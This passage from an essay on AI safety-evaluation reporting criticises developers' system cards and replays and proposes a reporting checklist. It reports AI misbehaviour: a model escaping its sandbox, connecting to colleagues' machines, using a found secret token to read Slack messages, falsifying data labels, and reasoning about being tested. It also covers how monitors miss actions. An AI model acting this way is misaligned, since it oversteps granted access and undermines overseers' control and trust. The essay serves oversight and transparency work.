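The legal duties are much less specific than the voluntary ones. When large developers release a new frontier model, SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A company could probably satisfy this with a short paragraph about a replay that omits the sample size, although the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but a company can follow the Code or show compliance in another way. Model reports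 under the Code go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

TRIPOD+AI is the closest reporting guideline for forecasts of misbehaviour, because it covers studies that compare predictions with what later happened. But a report on an agent replay needs to explain more than a report on a study of patient records, because an agent changes its environment as it works, while old records stay the same whichever model is tested on them.

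None of the five documents has a specific requirement for any of the following:

- where the prefix ends, and what the replay leaves out after that point;
- which tools, files and permissions the developer restored, imitated or lacked;
- the results of a same-model replay;
- a check for information from after the original event;
- the number of runs in which the agent misbehaved, giving the safeguard something to catch;
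- a date for comparing the forecast with real use.

More recent guidance doesn't fill the gap. NAAIMES (2026), from an international network of government bodies that test AI, excludes tests of agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. OpenAI's July replay tested safeguards on agents, so the guidance excludes it on both counts. The network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to other documents for the rest.

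### How system cards have scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent the results to the companies for comment.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met by its best-reported test |
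|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The denominators differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. A report that handled each criterion as well as the best of the three reports did would meet 16 of 23 at least partly and eight in full. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. For instance, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a test of virology skills but no scores for human experts, while the other two companies did the reverse.

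No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, fully described its prompting methods, or stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last omission matters most for a safety claim, because a company that never states this can interpret almost any result as support for a decision it has already made.

An unexplained choice of method can hide a difference between models, as one case that Reed and colleagues describe shows. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers ran their harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI couldn't have followed the makers' recommended method,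 though, because they published it only after the report came out.

All three scorers helped write STREAM, and the reports predate it. The scorers also chose companies that already published more than most, so the industry average was probably lower. A high score wouldn't have shown whether the data were held out from tuning, because STREAM has no criterion for that.

### Warnings and corrections in recent cards

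OpenAI's cards now contain several useful warnings. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI cautions that its replay estimates reflect one point in time, and that users' conversations and its own processing software change over time. When OpenAI updated the software that runs HealthBench, a test of medical advice, it also recalculated older models' scores, which is the right way to keep a comparison fair when a test changes.

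Recalculated scores can still confuse readers if the company doesn't explain them. The table gives the share of difficult prompts that each model failed, as reported in the April and July 2026 cards.

| Category | GPT-5.4, both cards | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5.7% | 13.2% | 0% |
| Violent Wrongdoing | 2.9% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Gore (called "violence" in April) | 16.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% |

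In April, GPT-5.5 looked slightly safer than GPT-5.4 on violent wrongdoing. By July, its failure rate was twice GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4's score hadn't changed. OpenAI notes that comparison scores come from recent versions of each model and may vary slightly, but it doesn't say whether the model, the grader or chance caused the change.

GPT-5.5's fall to zero in the Hate row could reflect a correction, since OpenAI had explained in April that the model's high rate came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. But the July card also merges the old harassment test into the hate test. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had failed between 19% and 29% of the harassment prompts, yet their scores on the merged test are identical to their old scores for hate alone. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI dropped the harassment prompts or didn't recalculate the older models' scores.

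A report should give the number of prompts beside each score so that readers don't have to infer it. OpenAI doesn't do this for these scores. The Gore scores in both cards are all multiples of 1/65, so there were probably 65 prompts. If so, GPT-5.5's rise from 15.4% to 20.0% means 13 failures instead of 10. The standard error at that rate is about 5 percentage points, so the change could easily be chance.

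The July card makes a real advance on fidelity. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and published the results, with a median error factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It also plotted each category's error against the range that chance alone would produce. If the grader flags a responses in the replay and b in real traffic, from samples of equal size, the error factor should stay below about

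exp(1.645 × √(1/a + 1/b))

in 90% of cases when the true rates are equal. With 20 flags in each sample the limit is 1.68, and with 200 it is 1.18. An error factor of 1.5 is therefore unremarkable in the rarer category and good evidence of a faulty set-up in the commoner one. OpenAI acknowledges that several of its errors for misaligned behaviour are too large to be chance.

Errors for individual categories matter more than the median error. The same card reports that the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol found no calculator hacking. OpenAI's forecast for that behaviour had been 21 times too low for GPT-5.4, so a reader needs to know how well the new set-up reproduces calculator hacking before taking the zero as reassuring.

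Dated corrections have also become more common. The card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a change log of six entries, including the September revision of its alignment section. In an entry dated September 22, OpenAI reports that it ran Astra's HealthBench tests with the wrong configuration and has replaced the scores. This is far better than changing the scores silently. But the entry doesn't give the old scores or describe the mistake, so readers can't tell from the card whether the original scores were too high or too low. In another entry, OpenAI says it removed a chart "to reduce confusion". A correction should state the old and new values, the reason for the change, and whether any conclusion changed.

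Practice at the other companies is uneven too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests on the version it released, and described its test set-up, human comparison scores and decision thresholds. Google DeepMind honestly warns that scores from its revised tests aren't comparable with older ones, but a recalculated score for the previous model would be more useful.

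### A reporting list

The list below is for retrospective evaluations, held-out tests and replays. "Established" means an existing standard already requires the item in some form. "Proposed" means none of the standards above requires it, and it is included because of the failures and gaps described in earlier sections. Some items are partly established and partly proposed.

| What to state | Why readers need it | Basis |
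|---|---|---|
| 1. The claim, and the decision it supported | A result for employees' coding tasks may not hold for customers | Established (STREAM) |
| 2. The date of each choice, and what the team had already seen | A choice made after seeing results may have been fitted to them | Established for score thresholds (STREAM), proposed for other choices |
| 3. Eligible cases, exclusions and cases used | Six successes out of six mean little if there were 20 incidents | Established (TRIPOD+AI) |
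| 4. What the data were held out from | Data unseen in training may still have shaped the grader or safeguard | Established for model development (TRIPOD+AI), proposed for the rest |
| 5. Conditions restored, replaced or missing | A missing permission or network fault can remove the reason for misbehaving | Proposed |
| 6. Fidelity tests for each category | A replay can be accurate on average and wrong by a factor of 21 for one behaviour | Proposed |
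| 7. The grader, and how people checked it | False alarms can outnumber real cases of rare behaviour | Established (STREAM), proposed for checks on ordinary traffic |
| 8. Counts and intervals | "Considerably more" could mean four out of ten or 58 out of 60 | Established (STREAM, TRIPOD+AI) |
| 9. Baselines | Assuming no change may beat the forecast, and a monitor that always raises an alarm catches everything | Established in general (STREAM), proposed for these two comparisons |
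| 10. All runs, including abandoned ones | The best of 20 equal results looks better than the truth | Proposed |
| 11. Failures, with examples | A short description shows whether "low severity" is a fair label | Partly established (EU Code) |
| 12. Deviations from the plan | Readers can judge a change only if they know about it | Established in clinical trials |
| 13. Outside access | An outsider who read a draft has checked less than one who searched the logs | Partly established (SB 53) |
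| 14. A date for checking against later use | A forecast that nobody checks can't be wrong | Proposed |

Item 7 needs more than one number. The GPT-5.5 card reports that its monitor scored 97.6% on clearly severe transcripts, but rated as severe only 69% of the 63 transcripts that people had labelled borderline. Reporting only the first figure would have made the monitor look better than it is on difficult cases. Neither figure measures how often the monitor flags harmless work.

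Apollo Research's contribution to the Astra card is a good model for items 8 and 11. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. From these counts, readers can calculate 95% intervals of about 0.10% to 0.27% and 27% to 46%, so the difference is not due to chance. Apollo also disclosed that it had three days for the work and that Astra's reasoning often mentioned being tested. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

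Items 1 and 14 come partly from older safety practice. Nuclear and aviation engineers write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system, and criticises AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of release. A replay report that names no later check has the same weakness.

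They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company wanted to do. This list could be misused in the same way, because a company could fill in all 14 items about a poor evaluation. A total score would also treat a missing sample size the same as a missing job title. *Evaluation Cards* avoids this by showing which information is missing without giving a grade or a pass mark, which seems the better approach here as well.

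### Applying the list to the July 2026 replay

OpenAI's statement of July 20, 2026 is a convenient test case for the list. The replay helped the company decide to restore access to its long-running model, but the statement describes the replay in only a few sentences.

| Item | Result | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and decision | Answered | The safeguards caught more misaligned actions, and OpenAI restored limited internal access |
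| 2. Dates of choices | Absent | No date for the replay, the choice of cases or the standard for success |
| 3. Eligible and used cases | Partly answered | "A small set" of environments where the model had misbehaved, with no counts or selection rule |
| 4. Held out from what | Absent | Incidents shaped the new tests and safeguards, but nothing on whether any were kept back |
| 5. Conditions | Partly answered | New safeguards were on and the reconstruction was imperfect, with no details of what was missing |
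| 6. Fidelity tests | Absent | A warning that the model might not repeat its actions, but no measurement |
| 7. Grader | Absent | Someone judged the missed actions to be low-severity |
| 8. Counts and intervals | Absent | "Considerably more" |
| 9. Baselines | Partly answered | An implied comparison with the old safeguards, and no test on harmless work |
| 10. All runs | Absent | Nothing on repeated or abandoned runs |
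| 11. Failures | Partly answered | Three examples of missed actions |
| 12. Deviations from the plan | Absent | No plan |
| 13. Outside access | Absent | No mention of outside review |
| 14. Later check | Partly answered | No serious circumvention in several weeks of use, but no date or method for a fuller check |

The statement covers one item, partly covers five and omits eight. These gaps are partly excusable because it was a blog post about what OpenAI had learned, and the company may have a full internal record. OpenAI also disclosed more about its failures than it had to. In one missed action, the model connected to other running machines, and tried to reach some that belonged to colleagues, without a good reason. Readers may disagree about whether that was low-severity.

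A complete answer needn't be long. With invented numbers, it might read as follows:

*We had 23 incidents on file and could rebuild 14 of them. We ran each one ten times, and the model attempted a serious misaligned action in 52 of the 140 runs, in 11 of the environments. The old safeguards would have caught 19 of these actions and the new ones caught 47. The safeguards' designers had not seen four of the environments, which produced 15 of the 52 actions, and there the new safeguards caught 12. Two reviewers who did not know which actions the safeguards had caught rated their severity. The new safeguards also interrupted six of 200 ordinary sessions. We fixed all these choices on June 3 and will publish a comparison with real use by December 1.*

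From this paragraph, readers could see that the new safeguards caught 35 of 37 actions (95%) in familiar environments but only 80% in unfamiliar ones. They could also see that nine of the 23 incidents never entered the test, and ask what those nine had in common. The three most valuable additions to OpenAI's real statement would be the counts, the number of eligible incidents, and whether the designers had seen all of those incidents.

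### Objections to disclosure

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information, but the reasons apply to particular details and seldom to the whole list.

Although user privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations, it does little to justify withholding totals. Nobody can identify a person from the fact that the monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 coding tasks as severe. The risk is greater when a count comes from a small group, such as a single self-harm flag among speakers of a rare language in one week. A company can merge small groups into larger ones and still publish exact totals, along with the share of traffic it excluded.

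A company can describe example cases without quoting them, as OpenAI does in the Astra card. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Paraphrases have a weakness, because the company chooses the wording. An outside evaluator could compare a random sample of them with the originals, using employees' sessions or conversations from users who agreed to this.

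Security is a better reason for withholding details, especially about weapons or a monitor's instructions, which would help someone trying to evade the monitor. STREAM offers a workable solution in which the company leaves out the sensitive detail, shows it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. The statement has to cover the specific detail, as in "we read the monitor's full instructions and confirm that they did not change between the two tests." A general statement such as "an outside expert reviewed our methods" would give readers very little information.

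A breakdown of caught and missed actions could help an attacker if it showed, for example, that the monitor misses 40% of credential thefts. The company could then publish only the totals, which would rarely help an attacker, and give the breakdown to the evaluator. SB 53 allows redactions for security and trade secrets, but the company must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns permit. Replay reports could follow the same rule.

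Most items on the list take little extra work to report, because a developer that ran the evaluation carefully already has the information. McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. Checking the grader takes more work. The Astra replay produced 107 severe flags across the two models. If each transcript took half an hour to read, one person could read them all in about 54 hours, a small expense compared with running 108,436 simulated tasks.

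Finding missed cases and repeating replays can take much more work, so the effort should depend on the decision. A company changing the wording of a warning could skip the same-model replay and say so in its report, but a company restoring access to an agent that has escaped its sandbox shouldn't skip it. If there isn't enough time before the release, the company can publish its first results with a dated list of the remaining ones.

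Publishing test material can also spoil the test, because later models may train on it. This is a serious problem for tests that someone had to design, such as the honeypot, whose details are already public. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example to show readers what a test is like and keeping the rest private. A company could release the remaining items when it retires the test.

An outside body could also hold the test, but the options are limited for now. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST's program for testing models on hidden data will start with models that process images and text. It therefore won't immediately help anyone replaying a coding agent's work.

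Contamination matters much less for replays of ordinary traffic, because the company can draw new conversations each month and doesn't need to keep an old sample secret to run the next test. It would still keep the conversations private to protect its users, but it can publish the sampling rule, the exclusions and the counts without giving a future model anything useful to memorise.
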